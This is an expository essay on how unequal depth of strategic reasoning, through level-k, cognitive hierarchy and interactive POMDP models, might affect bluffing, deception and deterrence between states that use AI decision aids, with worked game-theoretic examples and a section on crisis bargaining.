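# How unequal ability to model an opponent affects crises between states that use AI decision aids

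## Reasoning about an opponent who reasons back

In a crisis between two states, each government tries to predict an opponent who is trying to predict it. Strategists have worried about this problem since the early Cold War, and game theorists have modelled it. AI decision aids are a new factor. This software gives officials or commanders forecasts, assessments or recommendations, while people keep the formal decision. If one side's aids let it reason through more steps of this mutual prediction than its rival can, or predict the rival more accurately, then bluffing, escalation and deterrence may all change, and not necessarily in that side's favour.

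Suppose a state blockades a disputed island and announces that it will fire on any supply ship that approaches after Friday. The neighbour whose garrison holds the island must decide whether to send a ship. If the blockading state would rather fight than give way, sending one means war. But it may have set the deadline only because it expects the neighbour to back down. The neighbour, suspecting this, might send the ship to find out. The blockading state might foresee this suspicion and fire a warning shot to show that it is serious, but the neighbour could interpret the shot as either real determination or part of a bluff. How each side should interpret the deadline or the shot depends on what it thinks the other side expects.

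The blockading state's *resolve* is its willingness to accept the losses of fighting over the island. Resolve is usually *private information*, something one side knows about its strength, potential losses or intentions that the other does not. Private information is a standard explanation of why states fight wars that leave both worse off. A *bluff* is a threat or signal of strength that a player would not or could not back up. To judge whether the deadline is a bluff, the neighbour needs an *opponent model*, a representation of what the other state wants, believes and will do that the neighbour uses to choose its own action. A good opponent model has to contain *higher-order beliefs*, which are beliefs about another player's beliefs, including that player's beliefs about oneself.

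*Deterrence* means using a threat to keep an opponent from starting something. It is stable when neither side gains by attacking or escalating and small errors do not change that. Higher-order beliefs can undo this stability. The economist Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined how a small initial chance of attack might grow as each side fears what the other fears, even when both are rational and understand their predicament. Making a threat vague does not solve the problem. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, pointed out that a government that says it will decide at the time whether to retaliate can look as if it is bluffing, because the enemy may already have guessed that it would prefer not to retaliate.

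### Common knowledge and equilibrium

Every student in a class may know that the teacher will be late but think that nobody else knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) uses this case to distinguish mutual knowledge, which everyone in a group has, from *common knowledge*, which everyone has, knows that everyone has, and so on without end. If one student announces to the class that the teacher will be late, this becomes common knowledge, even though nobody has learned anything new about the teacher.

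A rival's restraint in a crisis is hard to interpret without some idea of what the rival knows and how far it reasons. The same difficulty arises in a puzzle about two diners who have barbecue sauce on their faces. Each can see the other's face but not their own. The cook announces that at least one diner is messy, then rings a bell repeatedly until the messy diners wipe their faces. Neither moves at the first ring. Each then reasons that if their own face were clean, the other would have seen no sauce and wiped at the first ring, so both wipe their faces at the second. With more messy diners, the same reasoning takes one ring for each of them. The diners can learn from each other's inaction only because each can rely on the others to have heard the announcement and reasoned correctly.

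Game theorists usually end the regress with *equilibrium*, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. Crawford (2024), in *Strategic Thinking*, gives two reasons to expect it. Players may learn to reach equilibrium over many similar games, or they may reason their way to it, which works if they are rational and it is common knowledge that all of them follow the logic of the same equilibrium. Crises offer few close precedents to learn from, and an official who can follow equilibrium logic may still doubt that the people on the other side can.

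### Level-k reasoning

The main alternative drops the demand that everyone predict everyone correctly. A *level-k player* assumes that the opponent reasons exactly *k* minus 1 steps, and plays the best response to that. The chain starts from a *level-0 anchor*, the assumed behaviour of a player who does not reason about the opponent at all. If *u*(*s*, *a*) is a player's payoff from action *s* when the opponent takes action *a*, the rule is:

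*a*ₖ = BR(*a*ₖ₋₁) = the action *s* that maximises *u*(*s*, *a*ₖ₋₁)

Arad and Rubinstein (2012), in *The 11–20 Money Request Game*, designed a game that makes the chain easy to see. Two players each request a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20, and each receives what they request. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other receives 20 more. The natural anchor is 20, the largest safe amount. A level-1 player expects 20 and requests 19, for a total of 39. A level-2 player expects 19 and requests 18, and so on down. The payoffs to the player choosing the row are:

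| Own request | Other requests 20 | Other requests 19 | Other requests 18 | Other requests 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (level 0) | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 19 (level 1) | **39** | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| 18 (level 2) | 18 | **38** | 18 | 18 |
| 17 (level 3) | 17 | 17 | **37** | 17 |
| 16 (level 4) | 16 | 16 | 16 | **36** |

Against a level-1 opponent, a level-2 player earns 38 shekels. A level-3 player earns 17, less than a player who doesn't think about the opponent at all. Players do best by reasoning one step beyond the actual opponent, and they earn less with each further step.

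No single request is an equilibrium, because the other player could do better by requesting one shekel less or, against 11, by requesting 20. In equilibrium, players randomise so that each request they use is worth 20 shekels on average. A request of 19 is worth 19 plus 20 times the chance that the other player asks for 20, so that chance must be 5 percent. The same calculation gives 10 percent for 19, 15 for 18, 20 for 17 and 25 for 16, which leaves 25 percent for 15 and zero for anything lower.

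### How deeply people reason

Of Arad and Rubinstein's 108 economics students in Tel Aviv, 12 percent requested 19, 30 percent requested 18 and 32 percent requested 17. These requests correspond to levels 1 to 3 and made up 74 percent of the total, compared with the 45 percent that equilibrium predicts. By the students' own account, lower requests were mostly guesses, and only one student described 16 as a fourth step of reasoning. Given these frequencies, a request of 17 would have earned 23 shekels on average and a request of 15 about 16.

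Arad and Rubinstein conclude that people stop because they do not believe that others go beyond two steps. The certain shekel given up with each step down does not seem to explain it, since people still went no further than three steps in a version where every number below 20 cost the same three shekels. Lindner and Sutter (2013), in *Level-k reasoning and time pressure in the 11–20 money request game*, found the same shallow reasoning, and people learned little when they repeated the game. Play moved closer to equilibrium under time pressure, but this may have been a coincidence, so it would be rash to expect hurried officials to play better.

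In *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (Nagel, 1995), people in groups of 15 to 18 each chose a number from 0 to 100, and the prize went to whoever came closest to a fixed fraction of the group's average. With a fraction of two thirds, a player who expects random guesses averaging 50 should choose about 33 (the first step), a player who expects others to choose 33 should choose about 22 (the second step), and the only equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0. For fractions of one half and two thirds, almost half of the first guesses were near the first or second step, only 6 to 10 percent were at the third step or beyond, and nobody chose 0. The winning number in the two-thirds sessions was about 25, close to the second step, so a player who chose 0 because they expected everyone else to reason perfectly would have lost.

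Both experiments recorded only each person's first choice, and a single choice can have many causes. In *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games*, Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006) had 88 people play 16 two-player games without telling them the results between games. The games allowed hundreds of possible guesses, so a run of exact matches with one rule was very unlikely to be luck. Forty-three people produced such runs: 20 at level 1, 12 at level 2, 3 at level 3 and 8 who played the equilibrium. The other 45 were harder to classify, though most avoided plainly bad guesses.

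Costa-Gomes and Crawford also trained a separate group to play against a computer whose rule they knew. Most of them could work out the right guesses for any of the rules, including equilibrium. So the shallow reasoning in the main experiment came at least partly from simple assumptions about the other player, and probably not from a hard limit on what people can compute. A decision aid could change those assumptions without making its users better at reasoning.

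### Allowing for a mixture of opponents

A level-k player bets everything on one kind of opponent. In the cognitive hierarchy model of Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, a player who reasons *k* steps expects a mixture of everyone who reasons less. If *f*(*h*) is the true share of people who reason *h* steps, the player believes that the share is

*g*ₖ(*h*) = *f*(*h*) / [*f*(0) + *f*(1) + … + *f*(*k* − 1)]

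for every *h* below *k*, and zero for the rest. Players therefore know the relative numbers of the people below them but never imagine an equal or a superior. The shares follow a Poisson distribution, *f*(*k*) = *e*^(−τ) τ^*k* / *k*!, in which the single number τ is the average number of steps.

In the two-thirds guessing game with τ = 1.5, a two-step player expects 40 percent of the others to guess at random, averaging 50, and 60 percent to guess 33. The player therefore expects an overall average of 40 and guesses about 27, while a level-2 player would guess 22. A three-step player in this model guesses about 24, while a level-3 player would guess 15. The guesses bunch together as depth increases because players' beliefs become more accurate, and past some point another step of thought gains almost nothing.

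An average of about 1.5 steps of reasoning fits many of the games that Camerer and colleagues examined, but the figure varies considerably with the people and the task. Portfolio managers averaged 2.8 and game theorists 3.7, while a group of chief executives averaged 1.0, slightly below a group of 80-year-olds. Raising the stakes from one dollar to four roughly doubled the estimate in one game. In signalling games, where a player must infer hidden information from another player's message, the estimate fell below one, according to unpublished data from Camerer and colleagues. Of the games examined, these most closely resemble a crisis in which a state may be bluffing. None of the experiments tested governments, which have staffs and files, so the numbers are at best a rough guide to how officials reason.

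Crawford finds that the level-k and cognitive hierarchy models fit the data about equally well, but he prefers level-k. He objects that the cognitive hierarchy model requires players to know the average depth of everyone else's reasoning, which they cannot deduce from the rules of the game. A government facing one particular rival would most like to find out how deeply that rival reasons.

### Depth is one advantage among several

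*Depth of reasoning* is the number of nested steps of the form "I think that you think that I think" that a player carries out. A *depth asymmetry* exists when one opponent can carry out more of these steps than the other. This asymmetry is easy to confuse with other advantages an AI decision aid might bring.

Reasoning further ahead can hurt a player whose model of the opponent is wrong. Crawford borrows an example from M. M. Kaye's novel *The Far Pavilions*, in which a fugitive must ride north or south and his pursuers must pick a road before they learn his choice. South is warmer, which is worth one unit to each side. If the pursuers catch him, they gain two units and he loses two. A level-1 fugitive rides south for the climate, level-2 pursuers look for him there, and so a level-3 fugitive rides north. In the novel he does, and escapes. A level-4 fugitive would expect level-3 pursuers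 to look north, so he would ride south and meet the pursuers who actually went there. His reasoning would be valid, but he would be wrong about how far the pursuers had reasoned. A spy's report that they had gone south would have helped him more than any further reasoning.

More reasoning also cannot remove every limit on how accurately an aid predicts a rival. Schelling observed that a government's decision in a crisis may depend on who happens to be present or which studies are finished. An aid that treats the rival as a single calculating player can miss these factors, no matter how deeply it reasons.

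A player able to reason ten steps still needs to know how many steps its opponent reasons, or it can't tell where to stop. The opponent's behaviour may not reveal this, since level-2 and level-3 fugitives both ride north. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, built games in which levels 0 to 9 each lead to a different action, so that correct play against a level-*j* opponent is exactly level *j* + 1. The four AI models they tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, were much less accurate when given only 30 of the opponent's past moves than when given a description of its reasoning. Few rivals in a crisis will have left 30 comparable moves to study.

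The remaining difference is how easily the other side can predict one's own system. Pursuers who know that the fugitive always follows level-3 advice can wait for him in the north without any deep reasoning. He can protect himself by randomising. In this game's equilibrium he rides south one time in four, and pursuers who know those odds still do no better on one road than on the other. But against pursuers who are certain to go south, he gets a quarter of a unit less on average than if he always rode north. A state that relies on an AI decision aid faces the same choice between following predictable advice and randomising if its rival can obtain a copy of the software or question a similar commercial model. Even if the aid reasons further than the rival's staff, it may make the state easier to predict than its officials were without it.

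## Formal models of deception by the deeper reasoner

Level-k models describe a single choice, but a crisis lasts days or weeks, and each side revises its view of the other as it watches the other act. A player who reasons further than its opponent can therefore use its early moves to shape its opponent's beliefs. Formal models show how this kind of deception can work and why it often gains less than one might expect.

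### Planning around another planner

A *partially observable Markov decision process* describes one agent acting in a world it cannot fully see. The model specifies the possible states of the world, the agent's actions and their effects, the observations it may receive, and its rewards. The agent holds a belief, meaning a probability for each possible state, and updates it after every observation.

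*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) illustrates this with a game in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors and a prize behind the other. The payoff is 10 for finding the prize, −100 for meeting the tiger, and −1 for listening for a growl, which indicates the correct side 85 percent of the time. After one growl from the left, opening the right-hand door has an expected payoff of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, so the agent should listen again. A second growl from the left raises the probability that the tiger is there to about 97 percent and the expected payoff of opening the right-hand door to about 6.7.

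Now suppose a second player stands at the same doors. Whenever either player opens one, the tiger moves to a random side, and the growls heard so far no longer help locate it. Players can hear doors creak, but only with 90 percent accuracy. To judge whether its information is still good, a player must estimate whether the other has opened a door. The other player's decision depends on where it thinks the tiger is, which depends on the growls it has heard.

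The *interactive* version of the decision process handles this by making the other player part of the state of the world. The agent assigns probabilities to combinations of a physical state and a model of the other player. The simplest models are fixed habits, such as choosing every action with equal probability, and serve as the level-0 anchor. A richer model, called a *type*, consists of the other player's beliefs and everything else that determines its choices, such as its available actions and rewards. Because the other player may have beliefs about the agent, types can contain higher-order beliefs.

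When the agent sees the other player take action *a*, it revises the probability *b* of each type *θ* by Bayes' rule:

*b*ₜ(*θ*) = *b*ₜ₋₁(*θ*) × *P*(*a* | *θ*) / [sum over all types *θ*′ of *b*ₜ₋₁(*θ*′) × *P*(*a* | *θ*′)]

After the other player acts, a type gains probability if it was more likely than the others to take that action. In the full calculation, the agent also tracks changes in the physical world and in the other player's beliefs. To track those beliefs, it works out what the other player probably observed and how a player of that type would have revised its beliefs in response.

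### Why no hypothesis fits a deeper opponent

No computer can finish a calculation with endlessly nested beliefs, so Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi cut the nesting off at a chosen level. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical world. A level-1 agent also has beliefs about level-0 opponents, a level-2 agent about opponents up to level 1, and so on.

This cut-off limits what an agent can learn. A level-1 agent assigns zero probability to a level-2 opponent, and under Bayes' rule no evidence can raise a probability of zero. Evidence only shifts probability among the wrong types of opponent. Adding a level does not solve the problem, because a still deeper opponent is always possible. An agent able to model every opponent would have to model opponents who are modelling it. This self-reference leads to an impossibility much like Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent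 formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved.

Extra levels of reasoning also require a lot of computation. If an agent considers *M* models at each level, reasoning through *l* levels means solving on the order of *M*^*l* ordinary decision processes, or about a thousand for ten models and three levels. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) reduced the computation by tracking a random sample of possible beliefs at each level, though sampling beliefs does not reduce the number of plans an agent must compare. A state with more computing power could reason somewhat deeper, but each level would require more computation than the last.

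### A generous opening

*Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) simulates a player who exploits this blind spot in a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender receives one unit of money and offers the receiver a share of it, in steps of a tenth. If the receiver accepts, both keep their shares; otherwise, both get nothing for that round.

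The receiver expects one of three simple senders. One makes random offers. The other two are bargainers, who start with offers close to zero and raise them after each rejection until they would keep only their minimum share, which is a tenth for one and half for the other. The receiver should reject a bargainer's early offers to push the later ones up, but accept any offer from a random sender, because rejecting it won't raise later offers.

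A deeper sender, who also wants a minimum share but can simulate the receiver's reasoning, exploits this as follows:

1. The sender opens with a relatively high offer, which a bargainer would be very unlikely to make.
2. The receiver concludes that the sender is probably random. Suppose it began by thinking the three types equally likely, and that a bargainer would open by offering half the money only one time in 200. A random sender would do so one time in 11, so this single offer raises the probability of "random" from a third to 90 percent.
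3. The sender cuts its offers sharply. A random sender is exactly as likely to produce a run of low offers as any other run of the same length, so the receiver does not see the low offers as evidence against its conclusion.
4. The receiver accepts the low offers, because it believes that it cannot influence them.

In the simulations, the receiver's beliefs stayed wrong for all 12 rounds. When the deeper sender's minimum share was a tenth, it kept on average 40 percent more than the receiver expected, and this rose to 70 percent when its minimum was half. These figures compare the outcome with the receiver's mistaken forecast, so they do not measure how much more the sender earned than it would have by bargaining openly.

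The deception depends on the victim's model of its opponent including a category that fits any behaviour. An AI decision aid that allows for erratic rivals would probably need a similar category, and a rival who understood the aid could conceal its strategy by acting so that the aid classified it as erratic.

### Noticing that something is wrong

The receiver cannot work out what the deeper sender is doing, but it can notice that the results are odd. Random offers should average half the money over time, and this receiver is getting much less. Alon and colleagues built a defence on this idea, in which the receiver applies two checks to every type of sender it knows.

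In one check, the receiver tests whether the offers match that type's behaviour. If the type's offers do not depend on what happened before, the receiver can compare how often each offer appears with how often it should. For other types, it simulates many games, compresses each simulated sequence of offers with the file-compression program gzip, and tests whether the real sequence compresses about as well. A sender who keeps repeating one low offer produces a sequence that compresses too well. In the other check, the receiver compares its total earnings with the range it would expect from simulated games against that type.

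If a type fails either check in any round, the receiver excludes it for the rest of the game. Once no type remains, the receiver stops looking for a best reply and rejects every further offer. These rejections cost both players money. The deeper sender can simulate the receiver well enough to predict this, so the prospect of rejection can deter it from exploiting the receiver.

One setting of the checks made the split fairer, reducing the ratio of the sender's total earnings to the receiver's by more than 40 percent. A second setting also reduced the ratio, but games against the sender with the lower minimum broke down sooner, which sometimes left less money to share.

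Alon and colleagues also tried the defence in a game where one player's gain is the other's loss. Chance selects one of two payoff tables, which then applies for 12 rounds. The row player may know which table it is, but the column player does not, and neither sees any payoffs until the end. The row player receives these amounts and the column player loses them:

| Table and row | Left | Middle | Right |
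|---|---|---|---|
| Table 1, Top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Table 1, Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Table 2, Top | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Table 2, Bottom | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Suppose table 1 applies. A simple row player who knows this, and who expects the column player to choose at random, plays Top, because Top earns 2 points on average and Bottom earns only two thirds of a point. The column player can infer from this that table 1 applies and choose Middle, which gives both players zero. A deeper row player opens with Bottom instead, as if table 2 applied. The column player then chooses Left, expecting to lose nothing, and loses 4 points. In the simulations, the average gap between the two players' rewards was 7 points, close to the 8 that perfect deception would produce.

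A column player who reasons one step further still can see through this and choose Right, which earns it 2 whenever the row player chooses Bottom. The deceiving row player then has no hypothesis that fits these choices and dismisses them as random error. When Alon and colleagues gave this row player the defence, it noticed the misfit and switched to Top, the row with the best worst case. The column player's best response was then Middle, and both earned zero. The fallback worked better here than in the ultimatum game because playing safe did not require the row player to destroy anything of value.

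The main drawback of the defence is false alarms. With strict settings, the receiver in the ultimatum game also mistakes a truly random sender for a deceiver. It then refuses offers, which lowers its earnings and does not change the sender's behaviour, because a random sender does not respond to rejection. The earnings check can also react when the receiver does better than expected, although the receiver could switch this off. A decision aid with the same kind of check might treat a rival's unexpected restraint as deception.

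The deeper sender also adapted. It still posed as random, but it varied its offers so that they would not compress too well, and it gave away enough to keep the receiver's earnings within the expected range. The sender with the lower minimum kept this up until it could continue only by making unprofitable offers, and then let the game collapse. The sender with the higher minimum took part only when the defence's settings were loose. Some settings cut the receiver's earnings by more than half compared with having no defence, and no setting was best against every kind of sender. The receiver cannot find the right setting by practising against deceivers, because it has no model of one.

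### Lying about where to attack

Governments can also lie about what they intend to do. Standard game theory has trouble explaining why this would work, because a fully rational enemy ignores a message that the sender could send just as easily if it were false. *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford 2003) explains how such lies can work by adding players who are not fully rational. Its example is the Allied invasion of France in 1944, when the Allies feinted at Calais and landed in Normandy.

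In the model, an attacker announces a target, and then the attacker and defender each choose Calais or Normandy at the same time. The attacker gains nothing if the defender guards the place attacked. A successful attack on Normandy is worth 1, and a successful attack on Calais is worth *a*, which is more than 1 because Calais was the better target if left unguarded. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains. If everyone is fully rational, both sides randomise, and the attacker gets *a*/(1 + *a*) on average.

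Some of Crawford's players are *Mortal*, meaning they follow fixed level-k rules. Mortal attackers all attack Calais, but some always lie about their target and others always tell the truth. Mortal defenders either believe every announcement or assume the opposite. The remaining players are *Sophisticated*. They know how common each rule is but not which one their opponent follows, and they choose the best reply to the whole mixture of possible opponents, including other Sophisticated players.

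In a presentation of the model, Crawford (2001), in *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, gives three conditions under which a Sophisticated attacker will announce Calais and attack Normandy:

- *Believing defenders outnumber those who assume the opposite.* Otherwise the attacker would do better to announce its real target.
- *a* × (share of believers) + (share who assume the opposite) < 1. A feint at Calais succeeds against both believers and Sophisticated defenders. The reverse plan, a feint at Normandy and an attack on Calais, succeeds only against believers but gains *a* each time. This condition makes the feint at Calais the better plan.
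- *The share of Sophisticated attackers is less than* *a* *times the share of truthful ones.* A Sophisticated defender who hears "Calais" cannot tell these two kinds of attacker apart. Guarding Calais loses 1 to a Sophisticated attacker, while guarding Normandy loses *a* to a truthful one. If truthful attackers are common enough, guarding Calais is the smaller risk.

Suppose that *a* is 1.4 and that 45 percent of defenders are believers, 15 percent assume the opposite of what they are told, and 40 percent are Sophisticated. Suppose also that 60 percent of attackers are liars, 20 percent are truthful, and 20 percent are Sophisticated. All three conditions then hold. The feint at Calais is worth 0.85 to a Sophisticated attacker, and the reverse plan is worth 0.63. If everyone were fully rational, the attacker would get 0.58.

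The Sophisticated defender in this example knows that a Sophisticated attacker is heading for Normandy but still guards Calais. Across all possible attackers, this defender loses an average of 0.20, compared with 1.04 for a believer, although the decision looks like an intelligence failure when judged by that one battle.

Sophisticated players lose their advantage over Mortals when they are common on both sides. They then randomise in a way that cancels out the gains from fooling Mortals, so both types have the same expected payoff. If AI decision aids made most governments Sophisticated in this sense, the aids would no longer give any of them an advantage in this game.

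Better intelligence does not necessarily protect the defender either. Crawford describes a model by Hendricks and McAfee in which a feint requires real forces and the defender receives a noisy signal of how the attacker has deployed them. When the signal is poor, improving it hurts the attacker. Once the signal is fairly good, the attacker randomises its deployment so that the signal reveals nothing, and further improvements in accuracy help the attacker.

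### Diminishing returns to depth

Alon and colleagues describe players who reason less deeply and have no special defence as "doomed" to manipulation. But their simulations cover only the lowest levels, and simulations at greater depth suggest that the advantage soon fades. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013), in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, had programs play one another at rock–paper–scissors, two five-action variants of it, and a game in which players bid numbered tokens over five rounds. Each program played the same opponent 20 times in a row, or 50 times in the bidding game.

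A zero-order program predicts the opponent's next move from the opponent's past moves. A first-order program predicts what a zero-order program would do in the opponent's position, a second-order program predicts what a first-order program would do there, and so on. Each program also tracks which orders of reasoning have predicted well and relies more on those.

Programs clearly beat opponents one order below them up to the second order. Third-order programs were only marginally better than second-order ones, and sometimes lost to opponents who learned slowly. When fourth-order programs played third-order ones, the program that adapted faster to new information usually won at rock–paper–scissors, and the bidding game mostly ended in a tie. Programs several orders ahead of their opponents did no better than programs one order ahead.

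De Weerd and colleagues attribute the weak results of third-order programs to how their opponents react. When all of a second-order program's predictions fail, its confidence in them falls and it returns to zero-order play. The third-order program adjusts to exploit this, but the second-order program can detect the adjusted behaviour, and its confidence rises again. These repeated changes in strategy make the second-order program hard to model. It gets some of the protection that Alon and colleagues had to build into their receiver, because it stops relying on an opponent model that has failed.

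Deeper reasoning also helped less when the opponent was hard to predict for other reasons. In one of the five-action games, every move has two winning replies, so a program that expects a certain move may have no reason to prefer either reply, and an opponent that reasons more deeply can't predict which it will pick. In plain rock–paper–scissors, remembering the opponent's past behaviour seemed more useful than modelling its reasoning. If officials already reason about two steps ahead, as many laboratory subjects do, a decision aid that reasons further may add little in contests like these.

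Both sides in a crisis usually want to avoid war, so it is not a pure contest. In *Negotiating with other minds* (De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2017), first-order reasoning was of limited use to programs negotiating with incomplete information, but second-order reasoning helped greatly because it let them work out how to communicate their interests. People who negotiated with these programs used second-order reasoning without prompting when the program did too. In the trading simulations in *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind* (De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2014), the gains again shrink beyond the second order. *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations* (De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2022) argues that the value of deeper reasoning may also depend on the setting.

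### Players who choose their depth

These models fix how far each player reasons. *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning* (Alaoui and Penta, 2014) treats depth as closer to a decision. Its players act as if they weigh the benefit of reasoning further, which depends on the stakes, against the effort it takes, which depends on their skill. Their actions then depend on how far they have reasoned and how far they think their opponent has.

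In the 11–20 game, for example, a player able to reason four steps who expects the opponent to stop after one should request 18 shekels, the level-2 choice. The same player might request 16 against an opponent with a reputation for cleverness. A player who can reason only two steps will request 18 against both. An observer who saw only the first game could not tell the two players apart, so a rival that behaves simply may be able to reason more deeply but expect little of its opponent.

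On this account, a decision aid changes behaviour by reducing the effort that each step of reasoning takes. The high stakes of a crisis should also encourage deeper reasoning, which fits the finding of Camerer and colleagues that people reasoned further in one game when the prizes were larger. A rival that learns a government has acquired an aid may change its own plans because it expects that government to reason more deeply, even before the aid has produced any advice.

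### How states differ from these players

The successful deceivers in these models know a great deal about their victims. The deeper sender in the ultimatum game can simulate the receiver exactly, including how random its choices are. Crawford's Sophisticated players know the share of each type in the population. Crawford argues that people could learn such shares from many loosely similar conflicts, but a government in a crisis faces one particular rival. If that rival assumes the opposite of what it hears, it will respond to a feint at Calais by defending Normandy, where the real attack is coming.

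The receiver's checks on whether behaviour looks typical are least reliable early in a game, when there is little behaviour to compare, and a crisis may end before they improve. Alon and colleagues also assume that a player's type never changes during the game, which is why their receiver can rule out a type permanently. But a government may change leaders or aims during a crisis, so a hypothesis that was wrong in the first week could be right in the third.

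Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume that no player can directly see or alter another's model. This assumption does not hold for software decision aids, because a rival may obtain a copy of one or tamper with its data. Either act would let a state that reasons less deeply mislead one that reasons more deeply.

The largest difference between the game and a crisis between states may be how much harm the fallback can do. A receiver who rejects every offer in the ultimatum game loses a few units of money. A government that reacted to a poorly understood rival with the same finality might cut off talks or use force, and a false alarm could then start the war that the policy was supposed to deter. Alon and colleagues suggest that a warning could be enough if the players could communicate, and that a graded measure of misfit could soften the reaction, but they tested neither idea.

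## Game theory of crisis bargaining and deterrence

War destroys things that both sides value. Two governments that agree on how a war would probably end should therefore prefer to settle on similar terms without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked what prevents such settlements, and later models of crisis bargaining build on his answer.

### The bargaining range

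Suppose states A and B dispute something worth $100 that they can divide in any way. In Fearon's model, each side can instead go to war at a cost of $20, with an even chance of winning the whole $100. War is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each side. Both sides do better than fighting if each gets more than $30, so A's share can be anywhere between $30 and $70, which is called the *bargaining range*.

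More generally, let the disputed prize be worth 1, let *p* be A's chance of winning a war, and let *c*ᴬ and *c*ᴮ be the costs of fighting. War is worth *p* − *c*ᴬ to A and 1 − *p* − *c*ᴮ to B. Both sides will accept a share *x* for A if

*p* − *c*ᴬ ≤ *x* ≤ *p* + *c*ᴮ

The width of this range equals the sum of the two costs, whichever side is stronger. If A's chance of winning rises to 80 percent in the example, the range moves to between $60 and $100 but stays $40 wide.

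Fearon's result requires that leaders do not enjoy gambling and can divide the prize. He thinks few disputes are truly indivisible, because states can add money or link the dispute to other issues, though domestic politics may rule out such deals.

Conflicting expectations can keep the two sides from seeing the range. If both are certain of victory, each expects $80 from war, and no division of $100 satisfies both. With these costs, the same is true whenever their estimates of their own chances add up to more than 140 percent, as when each estimates 75 percent. Leaders may disagree because of emotion or because war is hard to predict, but Fearon argues that fully rational leaders with the same information would reach the same estimate, so any disagreement between them must come from private information.

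States could in principle remove the disagreement by telling each other what they know. The difficulty is that they gain by lying. As an illustration, suppose A makes a final demand without knowing B's resolve. War costs a resolute B $20 and an irresolute B $40. With an even chance of winning, war is worth $30 to the resolute type and $10 to the irresolute type. If A demands $70, both types accept. If A demands $90, the irresolute type accepts but the resolute type fights, which leaves A with $30. Where *q* is the chance that B is resolute, the larger demand is worth

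90(1 − *q*) + 30*q* = 90 − 60*q*

This exceeds $70 whenever *q* is below one third. At *q* = 1/4, A expects $75 from the larger demand and knowingly takes a one-in-four risk of war. B cannot remove that risk by saying it is resolute, because an irresolute B would gain by saying the same, receiving $30 instead of $10 if A believed it. Fearon concludes that rational leaders may be unable to show their strength or resolve without creating a real risk of war.

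Secrecy can do similar damage. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–5, many Russians held Japan's army in contempt. Fearon cites the historian Ian Nish, who suggests that the army's policy of concealment may have caused this contempt.

### Knowing the other side's strength is not enough

The political scientist Thomas Chadefaux has modelled wars that occur even though each side knows the other's strength, because the two sides lack accurate higher-order beliefs (beliefs about what the other believes). A variation on the $100 dispute illustrates how this can happen.

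This time B makes the final demand. B is either weak, with a 50 percent chance of winning a war, or strong, with an 80 percent chance of winning. War costs each side $20, so war is worth $30 to A against a weak B and nothing against a strong one. Without further intelligence, A thinks B is strong with probability 2/3. War is then worth $10 to A on average, and B can demand $90 whether it is weak or strong.

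Now suppose that B is weak and that A has found this out, perhaps through a decision aid. B knows A's strength but thinks there is only a one-in-ten chance that A knows B's. If B demands $90, it expects 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 30 = $84. That is more than the $70 A would certainly accept, so B bluffs and demands $90. A knows that fighting is worth $30 to it, so it refuses the $10 on offer and the two go to war.

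An uninformed A would have accepted the $10, and B would have demanded only $70 if it had known about A's intelligence. The war happens because A's opponent model improved and B did not notice. A can't easily correct this by announcing what it knows, since an uninformed A would make the same announcement to get a better offer. A also profits from its secret, getting $30 instead of $10, while B gets $30 instead of $90.

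This war happens only if B's demand is final. Otherwise, B could infer from A's refusal that A knows the truth, and would then rather reduce its demand than fight. Whether states get the chance to revise a refused demand is central to a dispute about one of the most popular explanations of war.

### Can mutual optimism cause war?

According to the historian Geoffrey Blainey, wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. Political scientists call this the *mutual optimism* explanation. In *Mutual Optimism and War*, Fey and Ramsay (2007) argue that this explanation cannot hold if both opponents are rational, and use a dice game to explain why.

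Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own result. If both agree to play, the player with the higher number gains 1, the other loses 1, and each pays a small cost of less than one sixth. If either declines, nobody gains or loses. A player who thinks only about their own die will play with a 4, 5 or 6. But if Bob plays only with a 4 or more, Alice cannot win with a 4 and should decline. Bob can reason the same way, so both will now play only with a 5 or 6, and a 5 cannot win either. Once both would play only with a 6, every game would be a tie in which both pay the cost, so neither plays. Each player should infer from the other's willingness to play that their own chances are worse than they seemed.

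The general proof is short. Consider all the circumstances in which war breaks out. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the two sides' average chances of winning in those circumstances, *r*₁ and *r*₂ their average shares from a settlement, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ their average costs of fighting. If both sides prefer war, then *p*₁ − *c*₁ ≥ *r*₁ and *p*₂ − *c*₂ ≥ *r*₂. Adding the two gives

*p*₁ + *p*₂ ≥ *r*₁ + *r*₂ + *c*₁ + *c*₂

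The two sides' chances of winning sum to 1, and so do their shares. The inequality therefore requires 1 to be at least as large as 1 plus the costs of war, which is impossible. The proof assumes that both sides know when war is about to start.

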